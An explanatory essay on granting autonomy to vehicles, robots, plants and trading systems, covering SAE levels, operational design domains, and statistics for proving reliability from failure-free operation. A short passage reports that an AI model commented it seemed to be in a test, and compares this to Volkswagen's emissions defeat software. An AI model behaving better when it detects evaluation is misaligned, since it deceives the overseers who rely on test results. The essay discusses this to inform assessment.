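# Granting autonomy to AI systems in unforeseen environments: vehicles, robots, industrial plants and finance

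## What is autonomy, and what makes an environment unforeseen?

In engineering, autonomy is the range of decisions a system may make and carry out without a human approving each one. Adaptive cruise control has a little autonomy because it sets a car's speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead, while a driverless taxi has much more. Companies have given software this kind of authority over vehicles, warehouse robots, industrial plants and orders in financial markets. In each case, the people who grant the authority have watched the system work in some range of conditions, and it will eventually encounter conditions outside that range.

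More testing narrows that gap but does not close it. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, a research note from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, argues that no ordinary test programme could check an autonomous system's behaviour in every decision context it might face. Its users therefore need another reason to expect it to behave well in untested situations. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists a related problem: once a machine acts physically without human control, responsibility for safety moves from its user to the people who designed, developed and tested it.

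### What a system can do and what it may do

A system's autonomy is what someone permits it to do without approval, as distinct from its capability, which is what it can do. According to *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated driving from the engineering standards body SAE International, robotics researchers long used "autonomous" for systems with both the ability and the authority to decide independently. The word later came to mean little more than "automated", and SAE now avoids it. The older sense is still useful if ability and authority are kept separate, because either can increase without the other.

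DAISY, a hospital triage system, is capable but has almost no autonomy. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes how it applies clinicians' rules to a patient's vital signs, demographic details and reported symptoms, then proposes diagnoses, investigations, treatments and referrals. A clinician makes the final judgement. Better rules would make DAISY more capable but no more autonomous. If a hospital let it order blood tests without a signature, its autonomy would grow even if its medical rules stayed the same.

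The Department of Defense stresses that artificial intelligence is also distinct from autonomy. A lift controller with fixed rules acts autonomously when it makes thousands of trips a week that nobody approves. A language model that drafts letters for an editor may be far more capable, but it has less autonomy because it doesn't send them.

### Levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-step scale of automation in 1978 while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. At step 1 the human does everything. Over steps 2 to 4 the computer offers options, then narrows them, then recommends one. At step 5 it carries out its choice if the human approves, at step 6 it gives the human time to stop it, and at step 7 it acts and reports afterwards. At step 10 it acts and ignores the human. Autonomy as defined above begins at step 6, where the computer no longer needs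 the human's approval to act. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a NASA-funded study of airliners with one pilot instead of two, concentrated on steps 8 and 9, where the computer reports only when asked or when its own program calls for it. The study judged these intermediate arrangements harder in many ways than the extremes, because a person and a machine still have to work together.

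A single scale of automation can't show that a system automates one part of a job and leaves another alone. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore proposed in 2000 to rate four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. DAISY would rate fairly high on analysis, lower on selection and at the bottom on action.

The usual scale for road vehicles is SAE's, which has six levels. The level depends on who performs the "dynamic driving task", meaning the second-by-second work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it. This task does not include choosing the destination. The level also depends on who performs the *fallback*, the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of its intended conditions.

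| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A user ready to take over | Limited |
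| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Two steps on this scale matter most for what follows. From Level 2 to Level 3, the human stops supervising but must still respond to a request to take over, and the system need only keep driving for several seconds after making the request. From Level 3 to Level 4, the human is no longer needed as a fallback, so the system must be able to reach a *minimal risk condition* by itself. This is a stable stopped state, such as a car parked on the shoulder.

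The manufacturer assigns a feature's SAE level according to what it designed the feature to do, so the level does not measure safety. SAE International states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", because no set of tests could conclusively verify one. Poor performance does not change the level. A person who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car remains, in SAE's terms, its fallback-ready user. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when a test driver watches its every move, although its maker has so far granted it hardly any autonomy. SAE also explicitly denies that Level 4 is "better" than Level 2. A Level 2 feature under an attentive driver might well crash less often than a badly made Level 4 taxi, but one would have to count crashes to find out.

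### The operational design domain

A level also does not specify where the system works. The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, including places, speeds, weather, light, traffic and kinds of road. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts by day from a fenced seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along one prescribed route. All the conditions must hold at once, so the truck is outside its ODD at night even if it is on the right road.

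The manufacturer sets this boundary, and SAE notes that both technical limits and business reasons, such as revenue and risk management, can shape it. Level 3 and 4 features are supposed to enforce it by refusing to engage outside the ODD and by starting the fallback as the vehicle leaves it. In practice the boundary is often imprecise. Where lane markings fade for fifty metres, for example, a system may reasonably carry on by following its map or the car ahead.

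An unforeseen situation is one that the designers neither listed nor tested, and it can occur inside or outside the ODD. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless vehicle meets unannounced roadworks within its ODD, cannot find a way round, and has to ask a remote assistant for a new path. In another, it stops for a large object in its lane, which a person looking through the cameras identifies as an empty bag. A situation outside the ODD is not necessarily unforeseen, since snow may lie outside a taxi's ODD even though the designers expected it.

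### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

Ordinary safety engineering for cars deals largely with components that fail. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, assumes that a system is safe if it works as its designers intended. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published a companion standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a working camera may fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO calls such a weakness a *functional insufficiency* and the circumstance that exposes it a *triggering condition*. It says the problem is particularly relevant to machine learning.

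The standard sorts the scenarios a vehicle might meet into four areas, according to *What is SOTIF*, a guide from the software vendor Ansys. Area 1 holds known scenarios that the vehicle handles safely, and Area 2 holds known scenarios that it doesn't. Area 3 holds unknown unsafe scenarios, and Area 4 holds unknown safe ones. Engineers try to move scenarios from Area 3 to Area 2 by discovering them, and then to Area 1 by fixing the system or restricting its use.

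*Known* here means known to the engineers. With that in mind, four kinds of event that people loosely call "unexpected" come apart:

- **A rare event on the list.** One of ISO's examples of an event is a tree falling on the street 50 metres ahead. Few cars will ever meet one, but a team can write it down, simulate it and test the response. It belongs in Area 1 or Area 2 according to the result, and strictly speaking it is foreseen.
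- **Listed events in a new combination.** ISO describes a driver-assistance system whose sensing fails in one condition and whose driver-monitoring camera fails in another. Harm requires both conditions at once, and an inattentive driver as well. Testing each separately would not show what happens when they coincide. Thirty conditions, each either present or absent, make more than a billion combinations, so most of them will go untested, and the dangerous ones sit in Area 3.
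- **An event that nobody listed.** Here an ingredient is missing from the list altogether. United Airlines flight 232 came close to this in 1989. As Alves and colleagues recount, it lost all its hydraulics and the pilots steered by varying the thrust of the engines, something for which they had no procedure.
- **A lasting change in the world.** A city redesigns its junctions, or a new kind of scooter fills the cycle lanes. Scenarios that engineers had correctly placed in Area 1 can become unsafe without anyone touching the vehicle. This is one form of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use. Alves and colleagues warn that a learned system may then perform badly and still register high confidence.

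Simulation can help a good deal with unforeseen combinations of conditions. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a tool that turns conditions such as clutter, blocked views and narrow passages into layouts in a simulator, runs a navigation system through them, and flags any layout in which the system breaks a safety limit as an Area 3 discovery. Such a search can combine conditions in ways no engineer would have thought of, but it cannot test a condition that nobody built into the simulator. No test before release can help with lasting change, so ISO 21448 requires monitoring in the field once customers are using the system.

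Engineers cannot check the remaining scenarios in Area 3 one by one, because nobody has a list of them. ISO therefore asks engineers to show that the system responds acceptably in known scenarios and, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the requirement, that the remaining risk from unknown ones meets a criterion fixed in advance. One of ISO's example criteria is an accident rate per kilometre, derived from traffic statistics. The evidence for unknown scenarios is weaker, because it bounds how often something will go wrong without showing what will go wrong.

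### A metro and a taxi

Designers can make autonomy safe either by closing the environment so that little can happen in it or by building a system that copes with an open one.

A driverless metro takes the first approach. Walls, tunnels and platform doors keep people and vehicles off the track, and signals keep the trains apart. The train cannot steer, so it never has to decide whether to swerve. SAE's levels do not apply to vehicles that run only on rails, but they do cover similar road vehicles, such as the people movers and airport shuttles that have run at Level 4 on enclosed courses for decades. SAE International says that physical barriers and protection from weather make their task comparatively easy, and that a Level 3 car on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is much more technically demanding, despite its lower level.

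A driverless taxi shares city streets with cyclists, dogs, delivery vans, fallen cargo and police officers waving traffic through red lights. Its operator can restrict it to certain districts and keep it at the depot in snow, but cannot control what else enters those districts. The taxi therefore has to recognise what it meets, or at least respond safely when it does not. Responding safely is harder on a street than on a track. A train that stops is usually safe because signals hold back the train behind it, whereas a taxi that stops may block an ambulance.

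This affects how well a system's past record predicts its future performance. Ten uneventful years on a sealed track are strong evidence about the eleventh, as long as the track stays sealed, because the eleventh will contain much the same events. But someone has to build the walls, and the record is almost no evidence of how trains would perform on an unfenced line. Many real systems sit in between. A robot is close to the metro when it works in a factory cage and close to the taxi when it works in a hospital corridor.

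### Failure, assurance and control points

The *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per mile, hour, trial or demand. It depends on both the machine and its *operational profile*, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in use, so the same car can have different rates in Phoenix and Boston. *Reliability* is the probability of working without failure over a stated amount of use in stated conditions. If the failure rate λ is constant, reliability over a distance d is e^(−λd). A car that fails once per million miles on average then has a 99 per cent chance of completing 10,000 miles without failure and a 37 per cent chance of completing a million.

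*Assurance* is justified confidence, open to outside checking, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Tate compares it to licensing, which is also tied to particular uses. A certificate of roadworthiness does not cover a car for off-road military operations, and a car licence does not entitle its holder to ride a motorcycle. A safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, is a common way to set out the grounds for confidence. Design can make that argument easier. For example, Farrell and colleagues describe an inspection robot for nuclear facilities whose safety system is physically separate from its controller, so confidence need not rest on the controller alone.

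A *fallback* depends on what the surroundings allow. If an inspection drone in the same collection of cases loses its signal in a mine, it retraces its path out and lands. An aircraft in flight cannot stop this way. Its automation traditionally disconnects when conditions exceed what regulators have certified, and the pilots have to fly it themselves. Alves and colleagues point out that a lone pilot may be fighting a cockpit fire at the time, so the automation would have to keep flying in conditions for which nobody can certify it.

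The last term, *control point*, means a place where one decision governs many later ones. The examples below illustrate all five terms and do not describe particular products.

| Term | Vehicle | Robot | Plant | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Crashes per million miles | Dropped parcels per thousand picks | Unplanned shutdowns per year of running | Erroneous orders per million sent |
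| Reliability | Chance of a ten-hour shift in dry weather without a crash | Chance of 500 picks of familiar boxes without a drop | Chance of 30 days within temperature limits on the usual fuel | Chance of a normal trading day without an erroneous order |
| Assurance | Crash and mileage records that a regulator can audit | An outside engineer's test of the emergency stop | An inspector's proof that the safety shutdown works without the controller | An independent check that order limits hold |
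| Fallback | Park off the road and call for help | Put down the load and stop | Close the fuel valve | Cancel open orders and stop trading |
| Control point | Dispatch of a whole fleet | The scheduler that assigns work to every robot | A set point that several controllers follow | The gateway that releases orders to the exchange |

Granting an AI system autonomy at a control point differs from granting it autonomy over a single action, even if the software is equally good at both. A wrong steering command endangers the people near one car, whereas a wrong decision to send the fleet into a flooding district endangers the people near every car in it, even if each car drives exactly as its designers intended.

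## How much operation without failure proves a system reliable?

A record without failures puts an upper limit on a system's failure rate. The limit falls as the record grows but never reaches zero, since a car that kills someone once in a billion miles will usually get through its first million without killing anyone. The length of record needed depends on how low a failure rate the tester wants to demonstrate and with how much confidence.

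### The failure-free formula

Suppose a car has the same probability p of failing in every mile, and nothing in one mile affects the next. It completes one mile without failure with probability 1 − p, two miles with probability (1 − p)², and n miles with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants n to be large enough that a car with an unacceptable failure rate would probably have failed by then. If p is the highest acceptable rate and the tester wants confidence C, a car at that rate should have a chance of only 1 − C of finishing without a failure:

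(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the formula simplifies to

n = −ln(1 − C) / p

By the *rule of three*, n trials without failure show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below p therefore takes about 3/p trials without failure. If a warehouse robot picks 3,000 parcels without dropping one, we can be 95 per cent confident that it drops fewer than one in a thousand. The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up. At 99 per cent confidence it becomes 4.6.

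Here, 95 per cent confidence means that a robot whose failure rate is at or above the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of running this long without a failure. It doesn't mean that this robot has a 95 per cent probability of meeting the limit. That probability also depends on what else the tester knows about the robot, which the formula leaves out.

### Deaths per mile

Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would have to do so without a death. Google's test fleet covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

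Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they take far fewer miles to study:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without failure to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure such a rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
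| Miles to show a rate 20 per cent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A real fleet will eventually kill someone, and each death lengthens the test. If the tester allows one death, the test must be long enough that a car with the human death rate would finish with one death or none only 5 per cent of the time. This raises the 3 in the rule of three to 4.74 and the required distance to 435 million miles. Allowing two deaths raises the distance to 578 million miles, and allowing ten raises it to about 1.56 billion. These distances are valid only if the tester fixes the permitted number of deaths in advance. If a company extends the test after every death until the car passes, an unsafe car gets several chances, and its total chance of passing exceeds 5 per cent.

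The last two rows of the table cover harder tasks, estimating a car's death rate to within 20 per cent and showing that it is safer than a human driver. Random variation in a count of x deaths is roughly √x, so at 95 per cent confidence the relative error is about 1.96/√x. Reducing that error to 20 per cent takes 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that means driving 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the fleet of a hundred. Showing that a car is 20 per cent safer than a human takes about 5 billion miles for a 50 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement, and 11 billion for an 80 per cent chance. Kalra and Paddock give 215 billion miles, which they call "almost ludicrous", for a 5 per cent improvement.

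The death rate for human drivers also changes. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that is safer than this year's drivers may not be safer than those of ten years from now. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't show, before release, how often a driverless car will kill people. Commercial fleets have since made the required distances more realistic. Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by 2020 and has driven many times that since. But a company that gathers most of its miles by carrying passengers does so after its cars have been allowed on the road.

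### The limits set out in 1993

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem long before. A common target for a function whose failure could bring down an airliner is one failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes three billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that the reliability required of the most critical software is often higher than anyone can demonstrate, and that demonstrating it through failure-free testing would take infeasibly long.

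Butler and Finelli, working at NASA in the same period, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and examined two ways around it. One is to have separate teams write versions of the program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 demands, and fail independently, they fail together only once in ten billion. But separate teams may make the same mistake, and the only direct way to find out how often is to wait for joint failures, which are as rare as the failures the engineers wanted to avoid waiting for. Butler and Finelli say experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

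Butler and Finelli found that *reliability growth models* don't remove the need for excessive testing either. These models fit a curve to the falling number of failures as engineers remove faults, then extend the curve to predict future failures.

Researchers can fit such a curve to driverless cars' *disengagements*, the occasions when control passes from the software to a test driver. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. They recommend using the forecasts to plan tests, but warn against treating fewer disengagements as a sign of safety. Better software may make the test driver more trusting and less ready to step in when needed, and a company under pressure to lower the count can do so without making the car safer.

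Testing can demonstrate more modest targets. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) cites the protection systems at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The software-based primary system had a target of one failure per 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act), and the hardwired secondary system had a target of one per 10,000. Demonstrating these targets at 99 per cent confidence takes about 4,600 and 46,000 tests without failure, respectively, which engineers can run in a simulated plant.

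### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it on the road. For example, they may have checked the design of its emergency stop or driven it for years in simulation. *Bayesian inference* is the standard way to combine such knowledge with test results. The assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the results to get a *posterior*. A statement such as "the rate is below p with 95 per cent probability" can then be taken literally.

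Nobody can honestly supply a probability for every possible failure rate, so assessors tend to pick a mathematically convenient curve that roughly matches their beliefs. The choice of curve can determine the answer when there have been no failures, though it hardly matters when there have been many.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a remedy now called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend. Infinitely many priors fit those beliefs, and the method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after accounting for the test results.

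Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to cars. Their assessor holds two beliefs:

- With confidence θ, the car meets an engineering goal ε. In their example the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers.
- The rate cannot be lower than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or an engine can always fail.

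For a test without deaths, the worst prior consistent with these beliefs has just two spikes. It puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε, so that the good car is no better than its makers hoped, and the remaining 1 − θ on the limit p, so that the bad car fails as seldom as a bad car can and is therefore as hard as possible to expose. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car meets the limit is at least

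C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

and solving for n gives, very nearly,

n = ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε)

If θ, the assessor's prior confidence that the car meets its goal, is 90 per cent, the car must drive 69 million miles without a death to give 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. RAND's figure is 275 million. If θ is 10 per cent, the distance rises to 476 million miles, and if θ is already 95 per cent, the assessor needs no test miles. The formula gives almost exactly RAND's distance when θ is 50 per cent, so in this example prior evidence reduces the miles needed if it makes the assessor more than 50 per cent confident that the car meets its goal, and increases them otherwise.

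In that last case, the 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence from 90 per cent to 95, so the prior confidence of 90 per cent has to come from somewhere else. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem that contains no machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by established methods and look up how often similar subsystems verified in similar ways later proved faulty. This is a reasonable source of confidence, but 90 per cent is a lot of confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human before it has driven on a public road. The method spares the assessor from inventing the details of a prior, but if θ is too high, the resulting confidence will be too high as well.

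The method also cannot support a claim that the car is better than ε, however far it drives, and the miles needed grow without bound as p approaches ε. The worst prior depends on the question. For example, the prior that minimises confidence in a limit on the failure rate does not maximise the expected failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who reuses it to estimate the expected rate will err towards optimism.

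A death increases the mileage that the conservative assessor needs especially sharply. By the general version of the formula, one death raises it from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The worst prior now puts the good spike at the assessor's floor of one death in 10¹⁵ miles, where even a single death would be almost inexplicable, so the death is strong evidence for the bad spike. The result is sensitive to that floor, which the assessor may have chosen without much thought. With a floor of one death in 10¹² miles, the same calculation gives about 920 million miles.

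Where the stakes are lower, the required distance without failure becomes practical to test. For farm or industrial vehicles in restricted places, Zhao and colleagues consider a limit of one failure per 1,000 miles and a goal of one per 10,000. If an assessor is already 90 per cent confident that a vehicle meets the goal, it needs fewer than 1,000 miles without failure to show that it meets the limit, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three.

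### Trials that are not independent

All these calculations assume that the software stays the same, that the test contains the same mix of situations as actual use, and that the trials are independent. The second assumption is false whenever a company tests on easy roads and deploys on hard ones. Trials can also fail to be independent, even when the test roads match those in actual use.

Failures tend to come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several reasons: a car may make one mistake after another when conditions suddenly change, one error may corrupt a program's internal state and cause the next, and an aircraft may fly deeper into bad weather. Failures can also cluster across a fleet because every car runs the same software, so a thousand cars meeting the same badly marked junction are closer to one trial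 than to a thousand.

To see what this does to the evidence, let x be the probability that the system fails a test, and λ the probability that a failure follows a failure. If tests are independent, λ equals x. In the model that Salako and Zhao use, the probability of passing n tests in a row is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

For small x, this is close to the probability of passing n(1 − λ) independent tests. If λ is 0.9, each test counts as a tenth of an independent one, so the stricter Sizewell B target requires 460,000 tests instead of 46,000. If λ is 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test, so the probability of passing them all no longer depends on n. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands would then have a probability of almost 0.9999 of passing any number of tests.

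An assessor seldom knows λ, but may suspect that it is high. Salako and Zhao found that even if a conservative assessor gives this only a 5 per cent probability, confidence in the system rises, peaks and then falls towards zero as tests without failure accumulate. A very long run without failure begins to suggest that the tests could never have revealed one, because they were all too easy or the equipment for detecting failures was broken. An assessor in this position gains more from checking the tests than from running more of them. A few failures can even help, since mixed results show that the tests do not all share one outcome.

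The fall does not happen if the system might have no faults, as engineers can sometimes argue for a simple reactor protection system. An assessor who is 70 per cent sure of that, and who keeps the 5 per cent suspicion, can approach 93 per cent confidence but never exceed it. Salako and Zhao do not apply this argument to driverless cars, whose software is too complex for anyone to expect it to be fault-free.

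### What a software update does to the record

Strictly speaking, a new version of the software is a new system, and its record starts at zero. A fleet that drives a million miles a week needs more than five years to cover 275 million miles, and no company goes that long without changing its software. After a fatal crash, the company will also want to fix the cause, and Zhao and colleagues point out that the redesign could make the fatality data obsolete.

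One argument for still counting miles driven before a software update is that an unchanged safety subsystem determines how often the car has serious accidents, so updates to the learned driving software make little difference. This may be acceptable as a first approximation, but the subsystem exists to catch the driving software's mistakes, and an update changes which mistakes it has to catch. A brake monitor that was good at catching the old version's errors may be poor at catching the new ones.

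Zhao and colleagues propose a more explicit method. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the calculation again uses the worst prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. In their example, the old version has covered 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor was 90 per cent confident beforehand that it met its goal. The middle column below gives the number of miles the new version must then drive without a death for the assessor to be 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The right-hand column, calculated from the earlier formula, gives the number needed if the assessor held the same beliefs but the old version had never been driven.

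| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles, counting the old record | New miles, with no old record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0 | 69 million |
| 99 per cent | about 19 million | 79 million |
| 80 per cent | about 170 million | 194 million |

If the assessor is 99 per cent rather than 100 per cent sure that the new version is no worse than the old one (a confidence written φ), the new version needs another 19 million miles. When φ is 80 per cent, it needs more miles than the old version did, but the old record is still useful. Zhao and colleagues explain that the old version's 69 million miles assumed 90 per cent confidence that it met its goal. The assessor has no such direct confidence in the new version, and can be sure of only a 70 per cent chance that the old version met the goal and the new one is no worse. Compared with starting from 70 per cent confidence and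 no old record, using the record saves roughly 20 million miles. The saving is about 60 million miles when φ is 99 per cent.

The old version's record also helps only up to a point. At 80 per cent, once the old version has driven far enough, further miles without failure increase the distance the new version has to drive. This is because they make it more likely that the old version was exceptionally safe, and an update can easily make an exceptionally safe version less safe.

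The result therefore depends on how the assessor justifies φ. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-argument templates for the UK's defence research laboratory, one of which covers changes to a system in service. Its main claims are that the agreed changes are adequate, that engineers have implemented and deployed them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is sound. Under each claim, the assessor lists reasons to doubt it and tries to answer them. For a corrected speed limit in a map, the answers may well support a φ of 99 per cent. That figure is much harder to justify for a retrained neural network, because retraining to fix one kind of mistake can change the car's behaviour in unrelated situations.

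## What does a good record say about situations the system has not met?

A record of reliability describes the situations that produced it. A company that asks for more authority for a system usually wants to use it in a new place, in greater numbers or without the person who used to watch it. It therefore has to argue from the record to situations that the record does not contain. The usual argument is that the system has earned more autonomy by coping so far, surprises included:

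1. The system did well in many situations.
2. Some of those situations were new to it.
3. The new situations it meets in future will resemble those.
4. So it will probably do well in them.

Hospitals reason this way when they let a junior doctor work alone after watching her treat a few hundred patients, although her next patient may have a disease she has never seen. This works fairly well because hospitals know a good deal about how people cope with the unfamiliar. A doctor who doesn't recognize a set of symptoms usually notices and asks someone. We can't assume a machine will do the same, so each premise needs its own evidence.

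### Familiar miles and novel miles

Suppose a car fails once per 10 million familiar miles and once per 1,000 novel miles, where a novel mile contains a situation unlike any in the car's training or testing. If w is the share of miles that are novel, the overall failure rate per mile is

(1 − w) × 1/10,000,000 + w × 1/1,000

Where 1 mile in 100,000 is novel, the car has about 1.1 failures per 10 million miles. Familiar miles account for 1.0 of that and novel miles for 0.1, so its weakness on novel miles barely affects the total. If the company moves the car to a place where 1 mile in 100 is novel, the rate rises about 92-fold, to about 101 failures per 10 million miles, or one every 99,000 miles. The software and its failure rate on each kind of mile are unchanged.

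A long record in the original place would give little warning. Ten million miles there include only about 100 novel ones, and this car has a 90 per cent chance of completing those without a failure. By the rule of three, that would show only that the car fails in fewer than 3 of every 100 novel miles. A spotless record of 10 million miles therefore supports an upper limit of 3 failures per 10 million miles in the original place, but about 3 per 10,000 in the new one, which is a thousand times higher.

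The share of miles driven in unfamiliar conditions can also jump when a fleet stays in the same area. A December power cut in San Francisco stalled hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis at once, according to the article *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*

### Did the system really do well?

Volkswagen's diesel cars had an excellent record in laboratory emissions tests. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that their software recognised an official test from cues such as steering, speed and air pressure, and ran the full emission controls only then. On the road the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have revealed this, because each would have contained the same cues. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with onboard measuring equipment.

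Volkswagen's software was designed to behave differently under test, but a learned system can come to do so without anyone intending it, for example by relying on some regularity of the simulator in which it trained. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output sometimes included comments that it seemed to be in a test, which raises a similar concern, since a model that can detect a test may behave better there than in use. Defenders of earned autonomy can best reply by relying on records from ordinary service. If a driverless taxi has carried paying passengers for a year, its record for that year reflects its behaviour in actual use.

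A service record depends on what the operator writes down. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor inside a driverless car that either allows the driving software's next move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by letting a dangerous move through, but a coarse log may record only that it failed, without saying which way.

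They used conservative Bayesian inference to work out how much correct operation an assessor needs to see for 95 per cent confidence in the monitor. The missing detail makes no difference until the monitor fails. In one calculation, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who knows which kind of mistake it was needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain that confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who knows only that something went wrong. If the informed assessor's prior evidence leaves open the possibility that a good monitor never makes that kind of mistake, no number of further correct decisions will restore it.

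An assessor who knows how a monitor failed can end up less confident in it than one who knows only that it failed once. If the assessor knows that the monitor let a dangerous move through, they can suppose that a good monitor hardly ever does this, and that nearly all of its rare failures are needless interventions. The mistake is then strong evidence of a bad monitor. An assessor who sees only "one failure" cannot reason this way, so their calculation looks cautious but leaves out the most worrying possibility. To correct this, Salako and Muhammad calculate the confidence for every way of dividing the failures between the two kinds and keep the lowest figure.

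These numbers come from an illustrative example with an extremely demanding target, and they depend heavily on how rare the assessor thinks each kind of mistake could be. They also apply only between major software updates or changes of environment. The practical lesson, to log what kind of failure occurred as well as that one occurred, doesn't depend on the exact figures. Identifying the kind can take some work, though. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, the log doesn't show whether braking was necessary, so engineers have to simulate what the car would have done otherwise.

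Whether each situation was new to the system is an even more important detail for earned autonomy. A company that never noted this may have a superb record but no evidence for premise 2.

### Were any of the situations new?

A common situation can still be new to a machine. Philip Koopman, who has about 30 years' experience of self-driving car safety, defines an edge case in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* as anything missing or under-represented in the training data. A high-visibility vest is an edge case for a car whose developers avoided construction zones when they collected data. Conversely, a strange-looking vehicle that no engineer has ever seen may be easy for the software if it resembles a lorry from behind.

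The most useful evidence would be a list of *first encounters*, times when the system met a type of situation absent from both its training data and its earlier log. Later encounters count for less because the developers may have retrained the system in between. By the rule of three, 3,000 different first encounters without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in new situations of that sort is below one in a thousand. Miles driven without a first encounter, even a billion of them, would not help estimate that rate.

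Testers can create first encounters deliberately by keeping an environment secret from the developers. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up a research programme on such encounters called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). Some groups generated novelties while others built agents to detect and adapt to them, according to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023). According to *NovPhy* (2023), which presents a physics-based test of this kind, the programme counted a situation as novel if it violated an explicit or implicit assumption in the agent's model of the world. The novelty could be in an object, another agent, a relation or a goal, among other things.

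One SAIL-ON test used the board game Monopoly. An independent evaluator ran each trial as 100 games against three simple opponents, introduced a novelty during one of the games and kept it for the rest. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports the results for one agent, which won 76 per cent of its ordinary games. Across nine sets of novelties, its win rate ranged from 29 to 94 per cent. No competing agent had won more than 64 per cent of ordinary games, but the best competitor won 43 per cent in the set where this agent won 29 per cent, so the agent with the better record in ordinary games did worse in that set.

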